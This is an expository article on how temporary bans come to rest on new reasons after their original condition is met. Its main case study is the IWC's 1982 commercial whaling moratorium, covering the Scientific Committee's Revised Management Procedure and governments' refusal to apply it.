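# Moratoria kept in force on new grounds after their original conditions were addressed

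## How a temporary ban can come to rest on new reasons

A moratorium is a ban on an activity that is presented as temporary when it is adopted. Governments usually adopt one when they suspect that an activity does harm but do not yet know enough to write rules for it. They plan to let the activity resume once research has supplied the missing knowledge. In some cases, however, the experts report that they have done what the lawmakers asked, and the lawmakers keep the ban on grounds that had little or no part in the original decision. The leading example is the moratorium on commercial whaling adopted in 1982 by the International Whaling Commission (IWC), the treaty body of governments that sets whaling rules. Proposals to halt the training of more powerful AI systems until some safety condition is met raise the same possibility.

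### Terms and a test

The *stated condition* of a moratorium is what people must learn or do before the suspension can end, as the sponsors described it in the adopting text or in the debate. The *lifting rule* specifies who can end the moratorium, by what majority, and what happens if nobody decides. This last part matters because, without a decision, a ban ends only if it has an expiry date. An *added condition* is a requirement for lifting the moratorium that somebody introduced after its adoption.

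*Rationale drift* occurs when the people responsible have addressed a moratorium's stated condition, but its continuation comes to depend on reasons its makers did not give at adoption. The term does not imply wrongdoing. Supporters of a ban may change their reasons to dodge a promise, because they learned something, or because they now want something else, as they are entitled to.

Calling a particular case rationale drift takes evidence of three things:

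1. a reason for the ban that is on record from the time of adoption;
2. a finding, by the body assigned to judge the matter, that the work on the stated condition is complete;
3. a continuation that depends on other reasons.

The assigned body has to judge whether the condition has been met because everyone else has a stake. Opponents of a ban tend to declare it met early, and supporters late. Often, though, the body consists of scientists who can only advise the governments that vote on the ban, and a favourable finding may not oblige anyone to act.

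Dependence is the hardest of the three to establish because it requires showing that the ban would have ended without the new reasons. New arguments in the debate are not enough to show this, since people add arguments for positions they already hold, and the ban might have survived on the old reason alone. Better evidence comes from how members explained their votes and what they did when someone offered to meet their objections.

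### One ban on wells, told five ways

Suppose a regional assembly bans new wells in a valley until the water office works out how much people can pump without drying up the river. Members give that reason in the debate and write it into the resolution. Six years later the office delivers a figure and a method for updating it, and reports that it has answered the question. The assembly keeps the ban anyway, because enough members now think new wells would bring holiday houses, a worry nobody had raised at the start. This is rationale drift, though four small changes to the example would make it something else.

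In one variant, the office tells the assembly that it had too few gauges on the river to give a figure. The stated condition remains unmet, so the ban still rests on its original reason. This is true however many years have passed, even if the delay is maddening for the farmers or somebody's fault.

In another case, the office delivers its figure, but two dry summers then pull the river far below the level the method predicted. Members who bring up the river again have new evidence for the original reason. If the office withdraws its figure, that reason applies again. But if the office stands by the figure and only the members doubt it, they are overruling the body they appointed, and an observer would want to know why.

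The minutes of the original debate may show a dozen members saying they would vote for the ban to keep holiday houses out, regardless of the river. In that case the reason is an old one that is easier to see now that the argument about the river has gone. This is probably the hardest look-alike to rule out, because sponsors have a strong incentive to put the most widely acceptable reason in the text and discuss the others in private. The resolution alone is therefore weak evidence of what its supporters wanted. It also matters how many members held the reason at the start. If only two had holiday houses in mind then and ten more took up the worry later, the ban may well depend on those ten.

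Finally, the assembly might receive the figure, vote under its normal procedure, and rewrite the resolution to give protecting the landscape as the reason for forbidding new wells. Farmers may dislike that purpose, but they can now argue against it directly because it is on record. The old prohibition stays in place, but the assembly has made a new decision to keep it, which never happens in the drift version.

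An added condition does not by itself show rationale drift, and how its supporters respond when somebody tries to satisfy it is better evidence than its wording. Say some members accept the office's figure but want a meter on every well before they lift the ban. If people without meters would pump more than the figure allows, the demand serves the original purpose, and the original condition covered only part of what the river needed. If the same members then vote down every metering plan, protecting the river is a less convincing explanation for their support of the ban.

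### Why the reasons change

A ban can gain new reasons most easily when its supporters never fully agreed on one. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Cass Sunstein (1995) described how people in legal disputes agree on a particular outcome and a narrow, low-level explanation for it, while leaving the fundamental principle open. When an abstraction divides them, they move to something more specific. Sunstein approves of this practice because he thinks it promotes social stability and lets people with very different convictions show each other respect.

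Sunstein was writing about law, but his idea also applies to temporary bans, where the stated condition is the low-level explanation. A hydrologist, a lover of unspoilt views and someone who believes that nobody should own groundwater can all vote for "No new wells until we know what the river can bear" without agreeing on their deeper reasons. But in a moratorium, this agreement has a built-in end. Once the water office reports, the supporters no longer share an explanation, and each falls back on their own reasons. Some will vote to lift the ban. Others will find, or admit, that the river was never their main concern. One coalition can therefore contain both drift and long-held hidden reasons, which is a good part of why observers disagree about which they are seeing.

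Organisations, too, outlive their purposes and look for new ones. The sociologist Peter Blau called this the "succession of goals" in a 1955 study of two American government agencies. David Sills, also a sociologist, quotes Blau's explanation in *Voluntary Associations*: "The attainment of organizational objectives generates a strain toward finding new objectives." Members need something to work for, and the organisation needs a justification for existing. Few researchers have been able to watch this happen, because organisations rarely achieve clear-cut success. Sills was able to at the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the American charity that President Franklin Roosevelt created in 1938 to fight polio, just as the Salk vaccine was about to end the disease as a serious threat. He predicted in 1957 that the foundation would adapt, because its volunteers had already made it more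 than a single-purpose association. Ten years later it was still thriving and had taken up birth defects as its cause.

The adaptation was harder than that suggests. Baghdady and Maddock (2008), in *Marching to a Different Mission*, describe how the foundation's president, Basil O'Connor, foresaw the problem in 1951, four years before the announcement that the vaccine worked. His staff commissioned opinion polls and drew up 28 criteria for a new cause. They rejected old age and mental illness, in part because neither suited the foundation's research programme or its volunteers, and chose arthritis and birth defects, which suited both. O'Connor said that closing down an organisation with so much experience and popularity would be "a criminal disservice to the American people". The public was not persuaded. Donations fell for a decade after peaking at more than $64 million in 1954, and by 1959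 the local chapters in half of the states were insolvent. Contributions rose again only in 1965, after the foundation had given up arthritis and concentrated on birth defects. Baghdady and Maddock conclude that "if the public sees the mission as completed, it will move on."

When scientists report success, the campaign groups and government delegations that have grown up around a ban are in a position similar to O'Connor's. They have staff, expertise and supporters, and they tend to look for another reason to carry on. But the foundation had to win over its donors again every year, and for ten years it partly failed. Defenders of a ban with no expiry date don't have to win support for it again each year.

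Goal succession is also easy to confuse with what sociologists call goal displacement, in which people come to treat a procedure as an end in itself. A member who defends the ban on wells out of habit shows displacement, while one who now defends it for the sake of the landscape has a new goal. Sills notes that the new goals may be better than the old ones. Succession can also fail, as in his example of the Townsend movement, which campaigned for pensions for the elderly during the Depression. When the Depression ended, the movement turned to recreation and retail sales, and its membership collapsed.

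In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), Mahoney and Thelen use the term "conversion" for cases where a rule stays formally the same but people exploit its ambiguities to interpret and apply it in a new way. Their example is the YMCA, whose leaders gradually redirected it from a mainly religious mission to broad community work. They also discuss American Social Security, drawing on work by Alan Jacobs. President Roosevelt had workers pay for their pensions through contributions so that populist politicians could not expand the programme recklessly. Decades later, when the populists were long gone, the same arrangement protected the programme from conservatives who wanted to cut it. Different coalitions kept the design going for different reasons, some of which its makers had not foreseen.

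Conversion fits moratoria only partly. It normally changes what a rule does in practice, whereas a ban on new wells forbids the same wells before and after its supporters change their reasons for it. The term "drift" can also cause confusion. Mahoney and Thelen use it for a rule whose effects change because the world around it changes and nobody updates the rule. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party, for instance, held on to power partly by neglecting to move parliamentary seats to the growing cities. In *rationale drift*, the reasons for a ban change, but its effects may not.

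Their theory also gives a reason not to rely too heavily on conversion here. Mahoney and Thelen expect conversion where defenders of the status quo have only a weak veto. Where the veto is strong, they expect people either to leave the rule alone while circumstances change or to attach new rules to it, which they call layering. If ending a ban requires a large majority, its defenders have a strong veto, so the theory predicts inaction and added conditions more than a bold change in how the ban is used. That seems right up to a point. But part of their argument is that veto holders can block new uses of a rule as well as new rules, and this has less force when the veto holders are the people whose reasons have changed, because they don't need anyone else's permission.

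### The arithmetic of a lifting rule

If the ban has no expiry date and lifting it takes three-quarters of the votes cast, a motion to lift it fails when more than a quarter of those voting oppose it. If the valley's assembly has forty members and all of them vote, thirty must vote to lift the ban, so eleven can veto the motion. If a hundred members vote, it takes 26 to veto it.

Members don't have to give a reason for their vote, and those who vote the same way can have different reasons. Suppose four members still fear for the river and want meters first, four want to keep out holiday houses, and three think that selling groundwater is wrong. No group makes up more than a tenth of the assembly, but together their 11 votes defeat the motion to lift the moratorium, even though 29 members, or 72.5 per cent, vote for it.

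The same count makes the test for rationale drift more precise. If eleven or more members would block lifting the ban because of the river alone, the ban does not depend on any other reason, however much others object to holiday houses. The ban depends on other reasons once that number falls below eleven, and in the example it has fallen to four.

A few separate objections can be enough to produce a blocking vote of a quarter of the members. Suppose that each objection appeals to one member in ten, independently of the others, and that anyone with an objection votes against lifting the ban. With *k* objections, the share of members who hold at least one is 1 − 0.9<sup>*k*</sup>. Two objections give 19 per cent, which is too few to keep the ban, and three give 27 per cent, which is enough. If a simple majority could lift the ban, keeping it would take seven objections. Real objections cluster,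 since people who dislike an activity on one ground tend to dislike it on others, so the number of objections needed would be higher in practice. Still, on these assumptions, a new objection can only add to the blocking vote.

The IWC has a rule of this kind for lifting its moratorium. Under Article III of the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946), most decisions need a simple majority of the members voting, but changes to the Schedule, the annex that contains the whaling rules, need three-fourths. Abstentions are not counted. According to *The International Whaling Commission and the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission* (1995), the moratorium passed by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions, which was one vote more than the 24 required. Repeal needs the same three-fourths majority. If the same 32 governments had voted again, nine of them could have kept the ban,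 so sixteen of its 25 original supporters could have switched sides without ending it.

A supermajority rule can also work against a ban. As *The International Whaling Commission and the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission* points out, the terms of the whaling moratorium required a reassessment but no fresh approval, so those who wanted to end it needed a three-quarters majority. If the governments had instead agreed that the ban would lapse unless three-quarters of them renewed it, nine votes out of 32 would have been enough to end it, and those nine would not have needed a common reason either.

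## What the whaling moratorium required, and how scientists answered it

The IWC adopted its moratorium on 23 July 1982, at its annual meeting in Brighton, England. The measure is paragraph 10(e) of the Schedule, which has two sentences. They leave much unspecified, so readers have to piece together the stated condition from the wording and from what governments said in the debates.

### Paragraph 10(e), clause by clause

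Paragraph 10(e) overrides the rest of paragraph 10, which held the IWC's existing rules on how many whales people could take from each stock, a group of whales of one species living in a particular area. It sets the limit for commercial killing at zero for "all stocks", starting with the 1985/86 season for fleets on the open sea and the 1986 season for coastal whalers, "and thereafter", so the ban has no expiry date. It does not cover subsistence hunting by indigenous peoples, for which the same meeting agreed separate rules. The ban applies to plentiful whales as well as rare ones. Even the Seychelles, which sponsored the proposal, acknowledged that week that the minke whales of the Southern Hemisphere were in no danger of extinction.

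Zero catch limits were also harder to undo than a plain moratorium, because whaling countries would have to win a separate three-quarters majority for every stock they wanted to hunt. American congressional staff explained this in a report printed in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Review of the 34th International Whaling Commission Meeting* (1982).

In the second sentence, the Commission promises to keep the provision under review, "based upon the best scientific advice". By 1990 at the latest, it will carry out a "comprehensive assessment" of how the decision has affected whale stocks and "consider modification of this provision and the establishment of other catch ...".

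Paragraph 10(e) required the Commission to review the science and consider new catch limits, but not to adopt any. The governments did not specify what number of whales or degree of certainty would be enough to justify new limits. A government could therefore vote for a catch limit of zero every year and still comply fully with 10(e).

The requirement for an assessment is also oddly worded. Taken literally, it required scientists to measure how the pause had affected whales, but whales breed slowly, and four or five years without hunting would probably have changed most stocks too little to detect. The scientists who took on the assessment interpreted it more broadly, as a review of what they knew about whales and how to manage them.

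The review sentence was a late addition. On the Monday, the Seychelles' motion contained only the zero limits. The IWC's Technical Committee, where governments took a trial vote by simple majority, backed a version that would have started a year earlier. Before that vote, the Netherlands withdrew an amendment that would have ended the ban after ten years unless governments renewed it. By Friday, the negotiators had gone back to the later start and added the review. They needed the votes of governments that feared the whaling countries would walk out, and the promise of a review presumably helped.

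In exchange for those votes, supporters of the moratorium also agreed to abstain on catch limits for the coming seasons, which let the whaling countries reverse most of the cuts that the Technical Committee had recommended. According to the House committee's staff report, this made the 1983 limits about 6,000 whales higher.

Twenty-five countries voted for the moratorium. Brazil, Iceland, Japan, Norway, Peru, South Korea and the Soviet Union voted against it, and Chile, China, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland abstained. The Swiss delegate said he feared for the IWC's future and doubted that the proposal satisfied Article V of the treaty, which requires changes to the Schedule to rest on scientific findings. The IWC had had around 20 members through the 1970s, and eight to ten of them had voted with Japan. The new majority formed after 18 more countries, most of them opposed to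 whaling, joined between 1980 and 1982. By mid-November Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union had lodged formal objections, which under the treaty free a government from a rule it has voted against.

### What governments said they wanted

Morishita (2013), in *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium*, collected statements from the decade of debate before the vote. In 1974 the United States asked for a ten-year moratorium. Its commissioner cited falling catches of fin whales for the same hunting effort and the "gross uncertainties" that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization had recognised in the data. In 1979 Sweden said that the science had too many gaps, but that it was prepared to discuss reopening whaling on the basis of scientific results.

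At the 1979 meeting, the United Kingdom asked for more. It called for a moratorium so that scientists could thoroughly assess whale numbers and biology, and said that whaling should resume only if both the recovery of stocks and better killing methods justified it. It repeated both points in 1981. The British delegation said that other countries had a legitimate commercial interest in whaling, and that governments might consider lifting the ban if somebody could show beyond reasonable doubt that some hunting was safe, and if satisfactory killing methods were available. It had in mind "a moratorium and not a permanent ban".

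In the 1982 debate the Seychelles described its motion as "a catch limit proposal not a ban or a moratorium". St Lucia said much the same, and Spain called the measure a temporary interruption.

Morishita, a Japanese fisheries official who wants whaling to resume, chose these quotations to make a case, but they do not seem to misrepresent the speakers. The American staff report, whose writers were delighted with the vote, also records Spain denying that the proposal was a total ban and St Lucia insisting that it only set catch limits.

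Morishita leaves out much of the same report. The item on the agenda was "Ending of Commercial Whaling". The Seychelles had titled its proposal "A Negotiated End to Commercial Whaling", and argued that the industry needed the three-year delay to "wind down". Britain's competing motion, a year after its delegates had disclaimed a permanent ban, was for the "Cessation of All Commercial Whaling". When Japan complained that no scientist had recommended such a measure, Antigua replied that this was about more than numbers and that "the humane aspect is the overriding concern". In an earlier debate on sperm whales, St Lucia had compared killing them to casting Rodin statues into dinner plates. Morishita calls the moratorium an ordinary conservation measure "at least on the surface", and acknowledges that some countries were already arguing for a permanent prohibition in 1982.

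Later accounts from inside the IWC also give more than one reason. The background note to the IWC's *Statement issued at the conclusion of the special Commissioners' meeting* (2002) lists scientific uncertainty alongside "differing attitudes to the acceptability of whaling". Hammond and Donovan, two scientists who worked on the IWC's response to the moratorium, call uncertainty "one reason" that governments cited.

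Still, uncertainty is the only reason that fits the wording of 10(e), and most of the recorded speakers gave it when they explained what would allow whaling to resume. The stated condition was therefore that scientists should learn enough to set catches safely. Britain, at least, had a further condition about how whales are killed. 10(e) does not include it, but Britain had announced it twice before the vote, so it was not new when British delegates raised it again in later years.

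### Why the old procedure had failed

The New Management Procedure, the set of rules that 10(e) overrode, was a compromise the IWC had adopted in 1974, after a United Nations conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year moratorium in 1972. The rules relied on an idea from fisheries science called the maximum sustainable yield. A stock at its natural ceiling does not grow, because deaths balance births. Once hunting has reduced the stock, births exceed deaths, and this yearly surplus is largest at some intermediate stock size. That largest surplus is the maximum sustainable yield, the most that people can take each year without shrinking the stock further.

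The Schedule amendments collected by the American Marine Mammal Commission let whalers take up to 90 per cent of the maximum yield from a stock at or above the size that produces that yield. Whalers could take less from a stock up to 10 per cent below that size. Any smaller stock became a Protection Stock, closed to commercial whaling.

This rule is sensible if scientists know how large a stock is, how large it once was and how fast it can grow. The IWC's scientists often knew none of these with confidence, and the rule had no provision for lowering the catch to allow for that uncertainty.

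At the 1982 meeting, most members of the Scientific Committee thought that earlier estimates of the Bryde's whales off Peru were two to six times too high and that only about 1,000 were left. They recommended a catch limit of zero. A minority recommended 340, about a third of the whales the majority believed were left. The committee offered three possible limits for the fin whales between East Greenland and Iceland, the highest almost double the lowest. Some estimates were based on the number of whales caught per unit of hunting effort, which tends to conceal a decline in the population.

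Sperm whales in the western North Pacific were the worst case. The IWC had suspended hunting there in 1981 until the scientists and governments could agree on a catch limit. They held special meetings in March 1982 but did not reach agreement, and in July the scientists still had no recommendation. Seychelles complained that Japan had not released the data behind its population estimates. Argentina's delegate said that without scientific advice, governments would be voting on purely political grounds.

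In the early 1970s the Scientific Committee agreed by consensus that it could not justify a blanket moratorium on whaling, and in the 1982 debate Norway and Japan both stressed that it had not recommended one since. The case for the moratorium was that governments should stop setting catch limits until there was a reliable way to set them. Philip Hammond, a British scientist who chaired the committee when it finished its work, seems to have agreed that there wasn't one. In a 1993 letter that Morishita reprints, Hammond wrote that people had long recognised the old procedure as unworkable, which left the IWC with no mechanism for managing commercial whaling.

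### From an assessment to a new procedure

The Scientific Committee advises the governments and cannot set limits itself. Member governments nominate most of its voting members, so it includes scientists from both whaling and anti-whaling countries. Donovan and Hammond write in *Scientific Committee Handbook* that the committee does not decide scientific questions by voting. A unanimous recommendation from such a group therefore means more than one from a panel picked by one side.

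After the 1982 decision the committee began the Comprehensive Assessment, a review of the size, recent trend and productivity of the main stocks. According to the IWC, the scientists saw from the outset that they needed more than new estimates. They also needed a procedure that would work with poor data, because the data were unlikely to get much better. They spent more than eight years developing one, the Revised Management Procedure (RMP).

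The International Whaling Commission's Scientific Committee had to balance three aims when it designed a procedure for setting catch limits. The limits should be stable enough for a whaling industry to plan, the risk of a stock falling below a chosen level should be acceptably low, and the continuing yield should be as high as possible. These aims conflict, since the surest way to protect a stock is to catch no whales, which gives no yield.

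Japan and Iceland proposed a formula, and the committee then decided to consider an alternative from non-whaling countries as well. *The International Whaling Commission and the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission* quotes a 1992 newspaper article in which Kazumi Sakuramoto, who helped develop the Japanese formula, called this "rather ironic", saying that scientists who used to argue that whaling could not be managed had ended up designing a way to manage it. In 1991 the committee chose a procedure by Justin Cooke as the core of the RMP.

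By then the 1990 deadline in 10(e) had passed. Ray Gambell, Secretary to the IWC, wrote in *Whither Whaling?* (1992) that the work had taken longer than anyone had planned. The stated condition remained unmet until the scientists reported.

### How the catch limit algorithm works

The core of the RMP is a calculation called the catch limit algorithm. It requires two sets of figures for each stock: the number of whales people have killed each year since hunting began, and a series of estimates of how many are alive, with the margin of error for each. The estimates come from sighting surveys, so collecting these figures does not require killing any more whales.

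The algorithm contains a very simple model of a whale population:

*P*<sub>next year</sub> = *P* − *C* + 1.4184 × *μ* × *P* × (1 − (*P*/*P*<sub>0</sub>)²)

Here *P* is the number of whales now, *C* is the catch, *P*<sub>0</sub> is the number before whaling started and *μ* is the productivity of the stock. When the stock is at its original size, the last bracket is zero and the population doesn't grow. As the stock shrinks, the bracket approaches one and each whale adds more to the next generation. The numerical constant makes *μ* almost exactly the yearly growth rate of a stock at 54 per cent of its original size.

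Scientists call the ratio *P*/*P*<sub>0</sub> the depletion, *D*. The name is confusing, because a depletion of 0.75 means that three-quarters of the original number are still there. If someone knew all of these quantities, the catch limit would follow directly. Huseby and Aldrin (2006), in *Updated documentation of a Fortran 77 subroutine implementing the catch limit algorithm*, who follow the specification that the IWC published, give it as

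catch = 3 × *μ* × (*D* − 0.54) × *P*

whenever *D* is above 0.54, and zero otherwise.

For a stock of 100,000 whales with a depletion of 0.75 and a productivity of 0.02, the catch is 3 × 0.02 × 0.21 × 100,000, or 1,260 whales. The stock would originally have had about 133,000 whales. The table shows the catch the formula would allow if the same stock were larger or smaller, and how many whales the stock would add in a year without hunting, according to the model.

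| Depletion | Whales alive | Catch from the formula | Yearly growth without hunting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 113,333 | 2,108 | 892 |
| 0.75 | 100,000 | 1,260 | 1,241 |
| 0.65 | 86,667 | 572 | 1,420 |
| 0.60 | 80,000 | 288 | 1,452 |
| 0.54 | 72,000 | 0 | 1,447 |

When the stock is at 85 per cent of its original size, whalers take more than it adds, so it slowly declines. At 65 per cent they take well under half the growth, and it recovers. The catch and the growth balance just below 75 per cent. Because both are proportional to *μ*, they balance at the same level in fast-breeding and slow-breeding stocks. The catch reaches zero at 54 per cent, when there are still 72,000 whales and the stock is growing almost as fast as it ever will. The old procedure could also close a stock to whaling, but under this one the catch limit falls gradually over a wide range of stock sizes before reaching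 zero.

In practice nobody knows *μ* or *D*, and the RMP differs most from its predecessor in how it handles this uncertainty. The algorithm starts with every productivity from 0 to 0.05 and every depletion from 0 to 1, all equally likely, rather than a single best estimate. It also allows for surveys that are consistently wrong, including ones that count up to two-thirds more whales than exist. Each pair of productivity and depletion values, combined with the record of past catches, implies a complete history of the stock. The algorithm compares these histories with the surveys and gives more weight to those that fit.

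The Catch Limit Algorithm is designed to respond slowly to surveys. It multiplies their variances by 16, which treats every margin of error as four times as wide as the surveyors reported. As a result, one count that happens to be too high cannot raise the catch limit very far.

Each history also implies a catch under the formula, so the result is a range of possible catches, each with a probability. The algorithm sets the limit a little below the middle of this range. In the standard version, about 41 per cent of the probability lies below the limit. If there is at least a 41 per cent chance that the stock is at or below 54 per cent of its original size, the limit is zero, so a stock that is as likely to be below that level as above it gets no catch.

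The RMP produces low catch limits. As Japan was leaving the IWC in 2019, a group of Japanese scientists called the RMP Team prepared *Catch limits for western North Pacific sei, Bryde's and common minke whales*. The paper puts the number of sei whales at 34,718 and calculates a limit of 174, or one whale in 200. The limit in the worked example was about one in 80, even though the group used a less cautious setting than the IWC's. Doug Butterworth, a fisheries scientist on the Scientific Committee, said in 1992 that applying the RMP worldwide would close almost all fisheries.

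### Trials on imaginary whales

The committee tested the procedure with computer simulations because a mistake might take a century to show in real whales. A program created a population of whales, with ages and sexes, but the algorithm had no access to the population's true size or productivity. After 30 simulated years of hunting, the algorithm began setting catch limits. It received an inaccurate survey about every five years, the simulated whalers took their catch, the population changed, and the cycle repeated for a hundred years. The scientists ran each case many times with different random errors.

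The scientists used one of these cases, an almost untouched stock with very low productivity, to decide how cautious the algorithm should be. They adjusted the algorithm until the typical population after a century of whaling was at a chosen share of its original size. The committee worked out versions for 60, 66 and 72 per cent, and the IWC chose 72, the most cautious. This is the target for the stock's eventual size, and all catching stops if the stock is below 54 per cent.

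The target depends a lot on the length of the simulation. Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder (2006), in *Simulation trials for a re-tuned Catch Limit Algorithm*, extended the runs to 300 years and found that the populations were still far from settled after 100. In the long run all three versions left the stock at around 74 per cent, close to the balance point in the table. The choice of version mainly affects the number of whales caught in the first century.

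The other trials were meant to make the procedure fail. Aldrin and colleagues list the original set and reran much of it. In some trials, every survey overestimates or underestimates the number of whales by 50 per cent. In others, past whalers killed twice as many whales as they reported. Some stocks suffer random disasters that halve the population, on average once every fifty years. In other trials, the number of whales the sea can support gradually doubles or halves. One stock starts at 5 per cent of its original size, and in another trial the surveys stop once the RMP is in use. Several of these trials are barely plausible, and the scientists included them to find out whether the algorithm would respond to trouble by cutting the catch in time.

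Critics of whaling had rightly objected in 1982 that the numbers were too uncertain to use, and this approach answers them better than more data would have. The committee showed what would happen to the whales if people used the numbers and they turned out to be wrong in any of a wide range of ways. It did not claim that the numbers had become reliable. The approach's weakness is that the scientists could test only for errors they had thought of.

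### What the procedure settled and what it left open

In 1992 the committee unanimously recommended that the Commission adopt the draft specification. Some work remained on documenting the computer programs and on standards for data and surveys. In 1993 the committee finished its part of that, again unanimously, and reported that its work on how to set a safe catch was complete. The governments did not formally accept the result until the IWC's *Resolution 1994-5* (1994), by which time Hammond had resigned as chair in protest.

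The committee still did not have a catch limit ready for every stock. The algorithm applies only to baleen whales, which filter their food from the water, so it could not be used for sperm whales. It also depends on scientists knowing which whales belong to the same stock. If they mistake two stocks for one, whalers could take the whole catch from the smaller of the two. The committee therefore runs further trials on how the local stocks might be divided and mixed before using the RMP in a region. According to the IWC, even in 2004 the committee could have advised a catch above zero for very few areas.

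The RMP also did not settle whether whalers would keep to the limits. The trials allow for false reports in the past, but in the runs by Aldrin and colleagues, future catches are exactly what the algorithm permits. If real crews secretly took more, later surveys would probably reveal the decline eventually, but the algorithm gives surveys so little weight that it could be slow to respond. Inspectors and observers would have to deal with hidden catches. Clapham, Childerhouse and colleagues (2007) point out in *The whaling issue* that false reporting had a long history. A demand for inspection could therefore serve the original purpose of the ban, even though 10(e) does not mention inspection.

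The algorithm does not account for how a whale dies, so one that takes half an hour to die counts the same as one that dies at once. The IWC had handled that matter separately, and in 1981 it extended a ban on the "cold" harpoon, which carries no explosive, to minke whaling. Japan, the Soviet Union, Iceland, Norway and Brazil objected to that ban. Britain's second condition was therefore still unresolved when the RMP was finished.

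It was never the committee's job to decide whether people should hunt whales at all. Two of the three aims it gave the RMP, stable catch limits and a high yield, only make sense if there is a whaling industry. Gambell expected governments to weigh the scientific evidence together with their concerns about cruelty and the growing view that whales are worth at least as much alive as dead. Antigua's delegate had already told the Commission in 1982 which of these mattered most to his government, and a better way of calculating catch limits gave it no reason to change its mind.

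## From the 1993 resignation to the 2026 meeting: how the whaling ban stayed in force

The Scientific Committee gave the IWC's member governments a draft of the RMP in 1992 and the final version in 1993. The governments have met more than twenty times since, and the catch limits in paragraph 10(e) are still zero. Until 2006 they argued mostly about the Revised Management Scheme (RMS), a wider package meant to combine the RMP with inspection, observation and enforcement, but they never completed it. The table lists each decision with any reason governments gave for keeping the ban.

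| Date | Decision | Reason given for not lifting the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Governments accept the draft RMP | The scientists still had to finish data standards, survey guidelines and documentation |
| May 1993 | They leave the final RMP unadopted | Some commissioners cited scientific doubts, which Hammond rejected |
| 1994 | They accept the RMP but bar its use until the RMS is complete | Whalers might exceed or misreport their catches |
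| 1994 | They create the Southern Ocean Sanctuary | The sanctuary closes the Antarctic to commercial whaling whatever the state of the stocks |
| 2004 | They fail to agree on the chair's RMS package | Critics called its controls too weak and objected to linking the RMS to the end of the ban |
| 2005 | They reject Japan's version of the RMS, 23 to 29 with 5 abstentions | They disagreed about its contents and about the same link |
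| June 2006 | They stop joint work on the RMS, and declare by one vote that the ban is "no longer necessary" | None; repeal needed three-quarters of the votes |
| 2010 | They fail to agree on a ten-year compromise | They disagreed about the moratorium, research whaling, sanctuaries and trade |
| 2014 | They refuse Japan a quota of 17 minke whales | By Japan's account, opponents were against whaling as such |
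| 2018 | They adopt the Florianópolis Declaration, 40 to 27 | The IWC's role had evolved towards protecting whales |
| September 2024 | They adopt a resolution in Lima, 37 to 12 with 8 abstentions | Whales need to recover fully, ecosystems need whales, and other threats are growing |
| October 2026 | A proposal to reopen commercial whaling is withdrawn in Hobart | None adopted, because there was no vote |

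### A finished procedure that nobody adopted

When the governments accepted the draft in 1992, they also named the work they wanted done before they would complete the RMS. Much of it was technical, and the scientists finished their part within a year. The governments had therefore announced the RMS while the scientists were still working, two years before 1994, when, according to Morishita, the IWC "set up a new hurdle" by making the RMP wait for the RMS. The RMS was still an added condition, because 10(e) did not include it in 1982.

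When the governments met again in Kyoto in May 1993, they had the final version and the committee's unanimous recommendation. The scientists had disagreed on one point. A minority thought the RMS should require more monitoring of whale stocks than the RMP itself implied. The committee agreed on what other data the RMS should require, but left the governments to decide whether monitoring the RMP's performance should be compulsory.

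Several delegations in Kyoto praised the work and acknowledged that it was complete, but the Commission did not adopt it. It also rejected Japan's request for a coastal whaling quota and endorsed the idea of an Antarctic sanctuary. It asked the scientists to hold a workshop on how environmental change affects whales, a subject outside 10(e). Kazuo Shima, Japan's commissioner, told reporters that "we should not permit religious arguments in this field."

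### Hammond's letter

Philip Hammond resigned as chair of the Scientific Committee on 26 May 1993, in a letter to Ray Gambell, the IWC's secretary. He had joined the committee in 1981 and became its chair in 1991, when finishing the RMP was its highest priority. Much of the letter lists what the committee had finished: the specification in 1992, then the documentation, data standards and survey guidelines. He wrote that the Commission could now set up a mechanism for managing whaling safely, "regardless of whether or not the 'moratorium' was lifted."

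Hammond was therefore not asking the governments to allow any whaling. He said again in The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'* that adopting the RMP would not commit the IWC to ending the ban. Governments would first have to have difficult debates about whether whalers could kill humanely and what kind of international observers they needed. Opponents of whaling therefore risked little legally by adopting the RMP, though they would have found it harder to argue afterwards that the science wasn't ready.

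He wrote that their reasons for not adopting it "were nothing to do with science." Some commissioners, he said, had quoted the committee's report out of context to justify their refusal on "scientific" grounds. He asked what the point of a scientific committee was if governments treated its unanimous advice on a matter of primary importance with contempt. Morale on the committee was lower than he had ever known it. He could not justify asking colleagues to work so hard for this, or giving the work so much of his employer's time. He told The Independent that the work had taken up more than a third of his working time in the past year.

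Hammond's letter is strong evidence that the committee had finished its job. He was in a position to know, the committee had been unanimous, and as a British scientist he had no national interest in helping the whaling countries. The letter is weaker evidence of the commissioners' motives. Hammond did not name those who had misused the report or quote what they had said, and he was angry about years of neglected work. A commissioner who wanted observers on whaling ships before adopting anything would also have had a reason that was "nothing to do with science", and Hammond expected a debate about observers.

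He resigned only as chair, and agreed to continue in that role until a successor could take over. He remained a member of the committee and offered to keep running its steering group on management procedures.

Norway was exempt from the ban because of its formal objection, and in 1993 it allowed its whalers to take 296 minke whales, 160 of them commercially and the rest for research. *The International Whaling Commission and the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission* records that Sweden's foreign minister, Margaretha af Ugglas, responded that her country could accept limited whaling that did not wipe out the whales. This position fit the moratorium's original purpose unusually well, and Sweden had offered in 1979 to discuss reopening whaling once scientists had results. Her comment was a remark to the press, not a vote, but it shows that the governments opposing whaling did not all hold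 the same view.

### Acceptance with a condition, and a sanctuary without one

The governments accepted the RMP a year later, in the IWC's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme*, also known as Resolution 1994-5. They agreed that it completed "the main scientific component" of the RMS, and then reaffirmed that nobody should use it until every part of the RMS was in the Schedule. They still had to agree on:

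- an inspection and observer scheme that dealt with unreported and misreported catches;
- more international collaboration in the surveys that count whales;
- arrangements to keep total catches within the limits over time;
- the wording that would put the RMP and the rest of the RMS into the Schedule.

The Commission had a new reason to worry about inspection, having just learned that the Soviet Union had failed to report catching large numbers of whales, including blue, humpback and right whales. In its resolution, the Commission asked the secretary to investigate the old catch records and the scientists to work out what the findings meant for each stock.

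The Scientific Committee thought the catch limit algorithm already coped with environmental change, and advised that there was little to gain from modifying it further. The governments noted this advice, but considered that the coming workshops on chemical pollution and climate change might still affect other parts of the RMS. This left them free to raise the subject again.

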